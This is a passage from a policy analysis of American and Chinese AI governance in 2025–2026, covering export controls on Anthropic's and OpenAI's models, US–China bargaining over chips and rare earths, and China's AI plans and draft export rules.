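Lutnick wrote that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

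The terms went beyond that repair. DW reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. The company says it also promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. It would report serious misuse quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

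Anthropic could now legally offer Mythos 5 to foreigners without a licence, but did not do so straight away. It said it was still coordinating with the government on wider access for its partners at home and abroad.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

On the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it first gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's objection that this should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI launched the model more widely only after the administration agreed to it in July.

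*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these events amount to a licensing system, despite what the June order says about voluntary access. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

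The argument is persuasive for the most capable models. Under a licensing system, a developer needs permission to release a product and can expect trouble without it. OpenAI waited for permission, and Anthropic's experience showed what that trouble might be. Kessler himself told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's voluntary procedure. The prohibition on mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what officials may do under the June order, and Lutnick had used a different law.

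An ordinary licensing system, however, would publish its standards and let applicants appeal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called this one "opaque, almost vibes-based". He said the administration lacked the preparation and the experts to judge new models because it had earlier dismissed the risks. Within weeks of the cancelled ceremony, companies faced something close to the licensing Sacks had feared, but without the settled procedure the May order might have provided.

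The framework Trump had ordered did not make the system more open. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. They did brief the leading developers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report, says that the government would check whether new models could help make biological weapons or break into classified systems and the networks that control nuclear weapons. Officials had thus already widened the review beyond the June order, which mentioned only cyber capabilities.

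The review exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify. An executive at one of the companies that officials briefed said this made no sense, since such models can be just as dangerous. The exemption may reflect what the government can enforce, because it cannot recall a model that people have already copied. But that is a reason to test American open models before their release.

In September, the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. At the end of 2026, the government had an unpublished review process for advanced models and a precedent for stopping a release by private letter, but it had not published an export rule for models or their weights.

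### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

Anthropic was in conflict with the administration well before the June letter because it refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use AI models for any lawful purpose, and Hegseth argued that Raytheon does not tell the government how to use its missiles. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In early March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in their government work. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

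Anthropic announced Mythos a month later. This created a problem for the Pentagon, which had just given up what might be the most powerful cyber tool available. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, continued to use Mythos "experimentally" to test American defences and look for weaknesses in foreign networks. One former official said stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

On 5 June, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. In mid-July, the Air Force told major contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons and control software by 1 September, but within a month it suspended the order. Pentagon officials insisted that the ban remained absolute and said they had replaced Anthropic's models in almost all military systems.

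### Denial, alarm or punishment?

The legal basis of the June letter suggests that the government wanted to deny a dangerous capability to its rivals. Lutnick cited the risk from foreign military intelligence, and weeks earlier Hegseth's camp had wanted to keep such models from China. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, later compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons".

However, officials did not act as if China were the main concern. They barred British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones, then lifted the controls without announcing any special restriction on China. If Anthropic's tests were right, Chinese users could get the same results from a Chinese model. The administration was also licensing H200 chips for China. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found that combination baffling and could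 not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery".

It is reasonable to suspect that officials were punishing a critic, but there is also evidence against it. Sacks had called Anthropic "woke" and accused it of frightening people to win favourable regulation. The White House had supervised Mythos more closely than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI got a request where Anthropic got a legal order. But by June, Wiles had helped to reopen contact with the company, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), and Anthropic says it had worked with the government for weeks on the approach in the June order. Timing could also explain the difference in treatment, because Fable 5 was already public when officials became alarmed, while OpenAI could still delay GPT-5.6. And a government intent on punishing Anthropic would probably not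 have restored Fable 5 worldwide after 18 days in return for commitments that mostly extended what the company was already doing.

Alarm explains more of the record. The letter came three days after the release and followed a specific report. Officials relaxed the controls as Anthropic fixed the reported weakness, and they restricted OpenAI too. Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted that the lack of a process would lead to such a reaction, before anyone knew which company would trigger it. Anthropic had also helped create the alarm by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release. The security researcher Peter Girnus made a similar point, that some government will eventually believe a company that calls its product a munition.

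Bad relations may still have made the reaction harsher. If officials thought Anthropic was not taking them seriously, they would have been more willing to send an order instead of calling again. Kessler's denial that a call caused the letter does not rule this out, because officials can evaluate a risk hastily after hearing about it from an alarmed executive.

### The cost to American AI exports

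The Commerce Department sent the letter while it was taking applications for the American AI Exports Program, which was meant to persuade other countries to rely on American models. The cutoff showed those countries that they could lose access on a Friday evening without warning. Kerry (2026) writes in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* that the administration "set fire to its own strategy". Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, called the cutoff a wake-up call for Europe.

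Kerry, who was acting Commerce Secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic in 2013, compares the cutoff to that episode. After Snowden's revelations, American officials reassured their own citizens, and foreign customers started looking for suppliers elsewhere. The European Union's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. The comparison shows how long distrust can last, but the Anthropic controls lasted less than three weeks, and Kerry published his article the day Fable 5 returned. He counts 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to develop AI independently, most of which must have begun before June. His evidence shows that many governments already wanted to depend less on American AI, but it doesn't show how many customers the cutoff drove away.

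Even so, the market-share version of the race reading cannot explain the letter. Officials who wanted the world to depend on American AI would have treated reliable access as one of its main attractions. They could have asked Anthropic to repair the safeguard while Fable 5 stayed online, or at least exempted allies. The denial version does predict that sales will give way to security, as they did in June. But it does not explain the change from three weeks earlier, when the lead over China was the same and Trump refused to sign a much milder measure because it might slow American companies down.

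Policy also changed direction too often to fit either version. Within six weeks, the administration prepared a voluntary review, abandoned it, adopted a shorter one, banned foreigners from using two models and lifted the ban. Lindblom's method can explain the June order, which modestly extended existing testing on terms that Bessent's camp and part of the industry could accept, but not the letter, which imposed a worldwide prohibition under a new legal theory. Officials then lifted the ban in more orderly steps, allowing some users back, looking at the new safeguards and then allowing the rest.

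The agencies worked against each other for most of this period. They reached a settlement in the June order, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Commerce Department each a role, but ten days later Commerce acted without a formal review by the others. The Pentagon also continued to ban the company that one of its own agencies, the NSA, relied on.

An American model release in April and an American company's report in June set off these decisions, and neither was news about China. They would support the denial version only if the administration had already committed itself to restricting such models to protect its lead. Hegseth had argued for that in May, but he spoke for one of three camps, and the Action Plan had promised to keep advanced computing from adversaries, not to keep American models from everyone abroad. Drift therefore describes the weeks from 21 May to 12 June better than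 any other reading, although the review that officials built afterwards is more consistent than the process that led to it.

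## Bargaining with Beijing over chips and AI

Anthropic got the controls on its models lifted by negotiating with the Commerce Department. A harder test of American motives is whether China can do the same with the controls aimed at it. Officials who thought a control protected their lead in AI would be very reluctant to give it up for lower tariffs or a supply of minerals. Biden's officials refused to discuss such trades, but Trump's have made several.

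### Six meetings and two written agreements on AI

The table separates what both governments published from what only one side reported.

| Meeting | In both governments' accounts | In one side's account only |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats in Geneva, May 2024 | No agreement | US: concern about China's misuse of AI. China: protest against American restrictions |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Nothing further agreed on AI |
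| Trump and Xi in Busan, October 2025 | Each side suspends some export controls for a year | US: the leaders discussed Chinese purchases of American chips |
| Trump and Xi in Beijing, May 2026 | No signed agreement on AI | Press reports of talk about AI guardrails |
| Trump and Xi in Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | US: both sides will call the technology "super intelligence" |
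| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, November 2026 | No agreement on AI | US: humans must take part in military decisions made with AI |

Before the Geneva meeting, American officials told reporters that their technology policies were not up for negotiation. Biden later obtained the Lima statement on nuclear risk without easing any export control. The statement was not a treaty, and neither government has to show that it complies, but both published the same commitment. Sixteen days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls with its rule on memory and chipmaking tools, a step for which Biden was willing to accept retaliation. Beijing responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons.

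Trump has discussed AI at the same meetings as tariffs, soybeans and minerals. The Beijing summit in May 2026 produced no signed text on AI, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). Around that time, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

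On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" (Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026)). The two governments still announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American wording, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), nearly matches the Chinese wording in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). One difference is that the Chinese list keeps the term "AI", which the White House said both sides had agreed to drop.

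Neither text defines an incident. American negotiators had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear what either side would have to report. Kratsios added that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The next exchange was due by November, which Yonhap took to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen.

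After that meeting, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". If so, they went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But neither government published such an agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Xi says the two countries should keep AI under human control, and he does not mention the military. Bessent's wording is also vague, since an officer who quickly approves a list of targets drawn up by software is "involved" in the decision.

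### The rule on companies owned by listed companies

The clearest trade concerned the Entity List. The list identifies companies by name, and BIS had long treated a subsidiary as legally separate from its parent. A listed Chinese company could therefore buy American goods through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed, or set up a new one after BIS found the first.

On 30 September 2025, BIS published a rule that closed this gap. The Affiliates Rule automatically applied the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies, directly or through other firms, according to BIS's later notice in the Federal Register (2025). BIS added the listed owners' shares together, so if one listed company owned 30% of a chip designer and another owned 20%, an American exporter would have to treat the designer as listed too. The exporter also had to find out who the owners were.

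The rule made little difference to sales of Nvidia's best processors, because exporters already needed a licence to sell those to any buyer in China. It mattered more for ordinary chips, machine parts and software, which most Chinese companies can buy freely but listed companies cannot. A toolmaker's subsidiary, for example, might buy components for the machines China needs to make its own AI chips. BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save companies only 245 licence applications. That number probably understates the rule's importance, because an exporter that expects a refusal may drop the customer without applying.

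### What China could withhold

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which go into powerful magnets for cars, missiles and factory machinery. China's dominance in processing them gave it a way to hurt American industry. In April 2025 China responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks some carmakers outside China had to stop production lines for lack of magnets.

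Washington soon began trading export controls for access to minerals. In May 2025 BIS restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and in July it lifted the restrictions after negotiators reached a deal in London that covered rare earths. Washington also reversed its restrictions on the H20 in July.

On 9 October, nine days after BIS published the Affiliates Rule, Beijing announced much broader export controls. It added five metals to the seven it already controlled. From December, a foreign company would also need a Chinese licence to export a product made outside China if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. Officials would decide case by case on exports for making advanced chips or for AI with military uses. This claim to jurisdiction over foreign-made goods resembled the American foreign direct product rule, which BIS had used against Huawei in 2020 and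 extended to advanced AI chips in 2022.

China's commerce ministry cited the Affiliates Rule among its grievances. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, both from 1 November. Negotiators then worked out a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October. Both governments announced that, for a year, the United States would suspend the Affiliates Rule and China would suspend its October controls. The United States also cut some tariffs.

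Each side had thus withdrawn its latest measure and kept most of its older ones. The American limits on advanced chips and the Chinese licensing system from April stayed in force. The White House said that China would also issue general licences that would in effect end its earlier restrictions on rare earths, but China's announcement at the time covered only the October controls. Nearly a year later, according to Yonhap, the White House was still working with Beijing on shortages, trying to get shipments back to "appropriate levels".

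### When the suspension ran out

BIS had written the suspension so that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026. This was sensible for bargaining, since Beijing would lose the concession unless American officials renewed it.

On 5 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed a notice, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), that extended the suspension only until 10 January 2027. BIS gave no reason. It had not mentioned China or rare earths in the 2025 notice either, so anyone reading only the regulations would not learn what Washington got in return.

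Chinese officials were more open about the exchange. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry extended the suspension for two months to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that the talks took place in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September, just before and during Xi's visit. Xinhua's list of summit results includes an extension of the Kuala Lumpur deal.

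On 24 November, China also extended its suspension of some export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses until 27 January 2027 (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026)). These controls are presumably the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, because China had suspended that ban until 27 November.

Washington had released its rule on rented computing power eight days before that extension, and Beijing kept to the truce anyway. If Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held off on acting against Megaspeed for fear of a "blow up", as Trump suggested, he may have had more room to act than he thought. It is too early to be sure, because Beijing may be saving its complaints for mid-December, when Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

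BIS did little during the year-long suspension. It had promised to keep evaluating the risks from unlisted affiliates, yet its 2026 notice extended the suspension without changing the rule or considering the public comments on it. The Commerce Department also added no companies to the Entity List for roughly the whole truce, although the published terms did not require this. With the automatic rule suspended and no new names on the list, a listed company could set up a new subsidiary with little risk that BIS would restrict it.

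### The truce and the five tests

BIS tightened its rules in September 2025 and suspended the change in November. A year later it extended the suspension, and 11 days after that it tightened the rules on rented computing power. Neither version of the race reading predicts that sequence. The market-share version can explain why Washington would want American companies to sell to Chinese subsidiaries again, but not why it would let them do so only until the next deadline. An exporter can hardly build up business with a customer in China if the law may forbid the next delivery in January.

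The size of the steps only partly fits Lindblom's method of small adjustments. The Affiliates Rule covered a large number of additional companies at once, but the Treasury had used a similar 50% test for financial sanctions for years, so officials had some idea of how it would work. The suspension fits much less well, because BIS suspended the whole rule when it could have exempted civilian goods or raised the ownership threshold.

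Washington suspended the control when it conflicted with the supply of minerals. This is evidence against the denial version, though weaker evidence than the H200 sales. The makers of chipmaking machines and weapons need rare earths too, so a long embargo might have damaged the American lead more than the suspension did. Washington had no comparable need for a 25% tariff on H200s.

The timing suggests that the agencies coordinated poorly. BIS published the rule two weeks after a round of trade talks in Madrid, and Trump agreed to suspend it a month later. BIS probably wanted to close a real gap, and the negotiators later found that they could use the rule to bargain with Beijing. Officials might instead have written it as a bargaining chip they intended to give up, but BIS put it into effect at once, and nobody is known to have described it that way beforehand.

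The suspension was clearly a response to China's October controls, not to Chinese progress in AI or any fault in the rule. Deal-making explains it better than drift does, because each government was responding to the other's last move. Lindblom developed his idea of mutual adjustment for participants within one political system, but here it describes the two governments better than it describes the American agencies. The governments matched each other's suspensions, first of a year and then of two months.

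### Can a government race and bargain at once?

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war while they continued to build missiles. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and agreed in 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might cause a nuclear explosion. Bessent similarly separated safety from rivalry when he said that keeping humans in charge of military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

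He is right about agreements of this kind. The incident channel requires neither country to give up chips or models, and even a government determined to win would want to avoid a war started by a malfunction. Washington's support for the channel is therefore not evidence of whether it is racing. As a safety measure, the channel still lacks a list of events that call for a warning, which is what made the 1971 agreement usable. That list included unexplained incidents involving a nuclear weapon and signs of interference with early-warning systems. For AI, the two governments would have to decide whether to report, for example, a stolen model or an AI agent that had broken into another country's networks. They have an incentive to keep the terms vague, since a report would reveal what their systems can do.

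When it suspended the Affiliates Rule, however, Washington gave up a control that it had said it needed. Defenders of the suspension can argue that the United States could not replace Chinese rare earths in 2025, so it made sense to avoid a confrontation until it had its own mines and magnet factories. There is evidence that it was building them. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and to guarantee a minimum price for its output. The company plans to open a large new magnet plant in 2028.

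China also wanted more time. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) judged that Beijing wanted to extend the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. Which side gains from the delay depends on whether the United States can do without Chinese magnets before China can do without American chips and chipmaking tools. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind". If so, waiting favours Washington, but parts that Chinese toolmakers buy through subsidiaries could help China catch up sooner.

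Arms control is a less useful guide to this kind of trade. In 1972 the superpowers both agreed to limit missiles, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite. In 2025 Washington traded a rule on technology for access to minerals. It can track the rare earths it receives, but it will struggle to tell how much the subsidiaries' purchases helped China, because many of those sales need no licence.

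A government buying time until 2028 would also want a longer truce. The current one ends on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. Short renewals could add up to the time the magnet plant needs, but Beijing can ask for something new at each one.

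## China's own AI policy

Interpreting American AI policy as a race for dominance assumes that China is also trying to win. If it is, that aim should appear in Beijing's plans and decisions. The Chinese government publishes more plans than the American government does, often with dates and targets. But it explains individual decisions less, and outsiders know about many of its chip decisions only from press reports.

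### What the plans aim at

The oldest of China's current AI plans sounds most like a race. *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), issued by China's cabinet, the State Council, sets out to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. An OECD summary, *National New Generation AI Plan*, lists its goals as keeping level with competitors by 2020, leading the world in some fields by 2025 and becoming the primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan came five years before the first American chip controls, so it was not a reaction to them. But it also predates today's large language models, and its most concrete target is an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. A country could reach that target by selling ordinary software to factories, without building the most capable model.

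By August 2025 China's emphasis had shifted to putting AI to use. In *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called "AI Plus", the State Council promoted AI in six areas, including science, industry, consumption and government. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025), intelligent devices and AI agents are to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The targets are loose, since a cheap phone with a chatbot might count. The South China Morning Post points out that the directive stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that surpasses humans in capability, but it sees the emphasis on foundational capabilities as a sign of larger ambitions.

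The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the legislature passed in March 2026, returns to the language of leadership. It promises "extraordinary measures" to help China lead in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) notes that it is the first such plan since the American chip controls. Shiv Nadar University's *China pushes for technological self-reliance amid economic pressure and geopolitical tensions* describes self-reliance as a political priority. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the chapter on upgrading older industries still comes before the one on emerging industries.

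Abroad, China presents itself as willing to share its AI technology. In July 2025 it launched a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, sees as a continuation of the 2017 roadmap. Premier Li Qiang also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. By October 2026 the commerce ministry was promising the organization's members easier access to Chinese technology, much like the United States' offer to countries in "America's AI alliance".

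The firmest targets in these documents are for wide use of AI. Independence from foreign suppliers has become more urgent since Washington began withholding chips. The State Council also wants China to lead in AI, but it has not set a date for building the world's most capable model or said what it would give up to do so.

### The gap in computing power

Chips are China's main handicap. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) that the campus has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

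The estimate starts from satellite images of cooling equipment, which show how much heat a building can shed and therefore how much electricity its computers can use. Dividing that by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, estimates the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, which implies nearly 1.2 million for Colossus 2. Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, or about 12% of what Colossus 2 has now.

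Horinger has 170 megawatts for its computers, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Nvidia's H100 servers need at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. China has plenty of electricity, so it can tolerate inefficient chips more easily than a shortage of chips.

Comparing two sites could mislead if Chinese companies spread their computing over many smaller ones, but production figures also show a large gap. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The gap between what Chinese and American developers can use is probably smaller, because Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies own older Nvidia chips and rent newer ones abroad. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half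 as much as Nvidia. That looks exaggerated, because such an increase would bring Huawei to four times Nvidia's present output, and Nvidia would have to grow more than eightfold for the claim to hold.

### Why Beijing turned down chips

Beijing mostly discouraged companies from buying American chips, even though China was short of computing power. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that sales of its H20 chip would resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned the company over possible "backdoors" that would let outsiders track or disable the chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. The suspicion had some basis, because members of Congress wanted exported chips to reveal their location, and the AI Action Plan had just recommended exploring the idea. The Financial Times also reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's remark about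 getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology had insulted some of China's leaders, and that regulators responded by steering companies away from the H20.

In September regulators told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In November Reuters reported that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. When Washington moved to allow sales of the H200 to China in January 2026, Chinese customs officials at first refused to let the chips in, Reuters reported, and companies were told to buy them only when necessary. Beijing approved a first batch later that month. Few of the chips arrived, and in November about 600,000 were reportedly still in Hong Kong.

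Chinese companies obeyed, but they still wanted Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter to October, even though licences were available again. Yet Chinese companies reportedly ordered 2 million H200s after Washington agreed to allow their sale, and the Financial Times found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI had expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

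The restrictions deprived China of a lot of computing power. The H200s in Hong Kong have about seven times the processing power of Horinger. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that 3 million H200s would have given China more computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

A government that wanted as much computing power as possible could still have reasons to refuse the H200s. The usual explanation, that it was saving customers for Huawei, fits 2025 better than 2026, because by September 2026 Huawei could not meet demand at home and had put off selling its AI chips worldwide, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Chinese chipmakers would have sold everything they made even if the H200s had come in.

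Software is a better reason for Beijing to forgo Nvidia's chips. Engineers who cannot get them will report faults in Huawei's programming tools and work around them, which they have little incentive to do when Nvidia chips are available. China also had reason to doubt the supply, because Washington banned the H20 without warning in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later. Another sudden ban would hurt any company that had built its systems around the H200. On this view, Beijing accepted less computing power in the short term to get a chip supply that nobody could cut off.

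How sensible it was to refuse the chips depends on when the decisive advances in AI come. If they come in the next two or three years, Beijing gave up far too much. If the competition lasts for decades, the sacrifice may be reasonable. The refusals therefore suggest that China's leaders don't expect the race to end soon, or at least don't expect to win it. Officials blocked the H200, let some in and held up the rest, which looks more like Lindblom's small adjustments toward a fairly steady aim than the execution of a precise plan.

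### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed its own controls on AI exports. The draft would add 40 technologies to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 involve AI, and the rest involve solar power and biomedicine. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) counts 14 bans and 26 restrictions across the three fields.

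Most of the AI entries in China's draft export controls concern data, sensitive uses or computing hardware, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The draft would bar companies from exporting large models trained on what the government classifies as "core data", or agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It also lists AI chip design and the fast links inside large computing clusters. For large models, the thresholds are 10^26 training operations, 2 trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

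The first threshold is the one Biden and California chose. The last is relative, like the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan abandoned in 2022. A model drops out of the top ten as others overtake it, and a Chinese company might then export it freely if it is also below the fixed limits.

What matters most to foreign users is how a model reaches them. Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, report the commerce ministry's answers:

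| How the technology goes abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Companies or researchers have already published it | No control |
| Foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No control |
| A company newly releases restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| A company runs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
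| A company installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The open-source exemption covers only what is already public. A new release of listed technology would need a licence, which officials say they will issue almost as soon as the company files, though they could later become slower. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

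Beijing's draft would also let foreigners use restricted models remotely, while controlling the transfer of the technology itself. By contrast, Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic barred foreigners from using two models that stayed on the company's servers.

Companies must register certain transfers until the final catalogue takes effect. Announcement No. 48 from China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) includes transfers that give a foreign owner control of Chinese technology, so the government would learn of a foreign takeover before it happened. Stan quotes an account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week and received permission for open-source releases and overseas licensing.

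Officials gave safety as their first reason. They would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict exports of AI that helps find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing about cyberattacks. But safety hardly explains the entries on chip design. Global Times quotes the economist Cui Fan's hope that the catalogue will stop others from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology. The near-automatic licences for open models fit another aim, winning users abroad, where Chinese models have become more popular because of their low prices.

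Beijing may not have decided how to rank these aims. Chinese law requires "equal emphasis" on development and security, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance them. Webster points out that when Xi Jinping called for openness in a July 2026 speech, his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. A draft with many exemptions, interim registration and a month for comments lets the government put off the decision.

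Earlier Chinese rules developed in a similar way. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced the regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to the Communist Party's worries about online content. In its account, mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers turned those worries into rules through debate and bureaucratic wrangling. This process fits Lindblom's idea of mutual adjustment, even though China is a one-party state. The rules also put extra duties on Chinese developers for reasons unrelated to the United States.

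### Is China racing?

In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University argue that Americans overlook part of the Chinese effort because China is also pursuing approaches other than large language models, such as research modelled on the brain. The heads of leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's Eddie Wu, say openly that they want AGI.

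Others doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu wrote in The New York Times in August 2025 that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China was putting existing AI to use. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University doubts that there is a race to superintelligence at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pursuing one.

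The two camps partly rely on evidence about different people: Liang and Wu, whose companies train models, and the State Council, which sets state policy. The official vocabulary is also inconclusive, because the Chinese term that the Politburo used in 2023 can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI.

A country short of chips would act much the same whether or not it was racing. It would spread cheap models through the economy and publish its weights to win users, because it would lack the chips for the largest training runs. AI Plus may therefore reflect what China can do more than what it wants. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is better evidence, because it had a choice and took less computing power. The refusal counts against a sprint for AGI but is compatible with a long contest for technological leadership, which the 2017 plan also describes. On present evidence, such a contest is the most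 plausible account of the state's aim, though Chinese companies would go faster if they had the chips.

### If China is running a different race

American officials may still be racing even if China is not. The race reading is about their motives, and they could be seeking a lead over a rival whose aims they have misjudged. In that case, their policy would still be a strategy, but one based on a faulty premise.

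The case for moving fast would weaken most if China were not racing for dominance. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of an order on voluntary reviews of new models because it might make the United States lose its lead. If Beijing is not racing, and its companies have a fraction of the computing power of American ones, a delay of up to 90 days would have risked little. Lobbyists who say that state safety laws would hand victory to China would also have to explain what China would win.

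The chip controls would lose some of their justification but not all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended them on military grounds, and an army can use AI that falls far short of AGI. China could also change its mind and start racing to build AGI later, in which case a lead in computing power would be useful. But Washington would have to weigh these benefits against slowing ordinary Chinese businesses and giving Beijing a reason to build a chip industry beyond American control.

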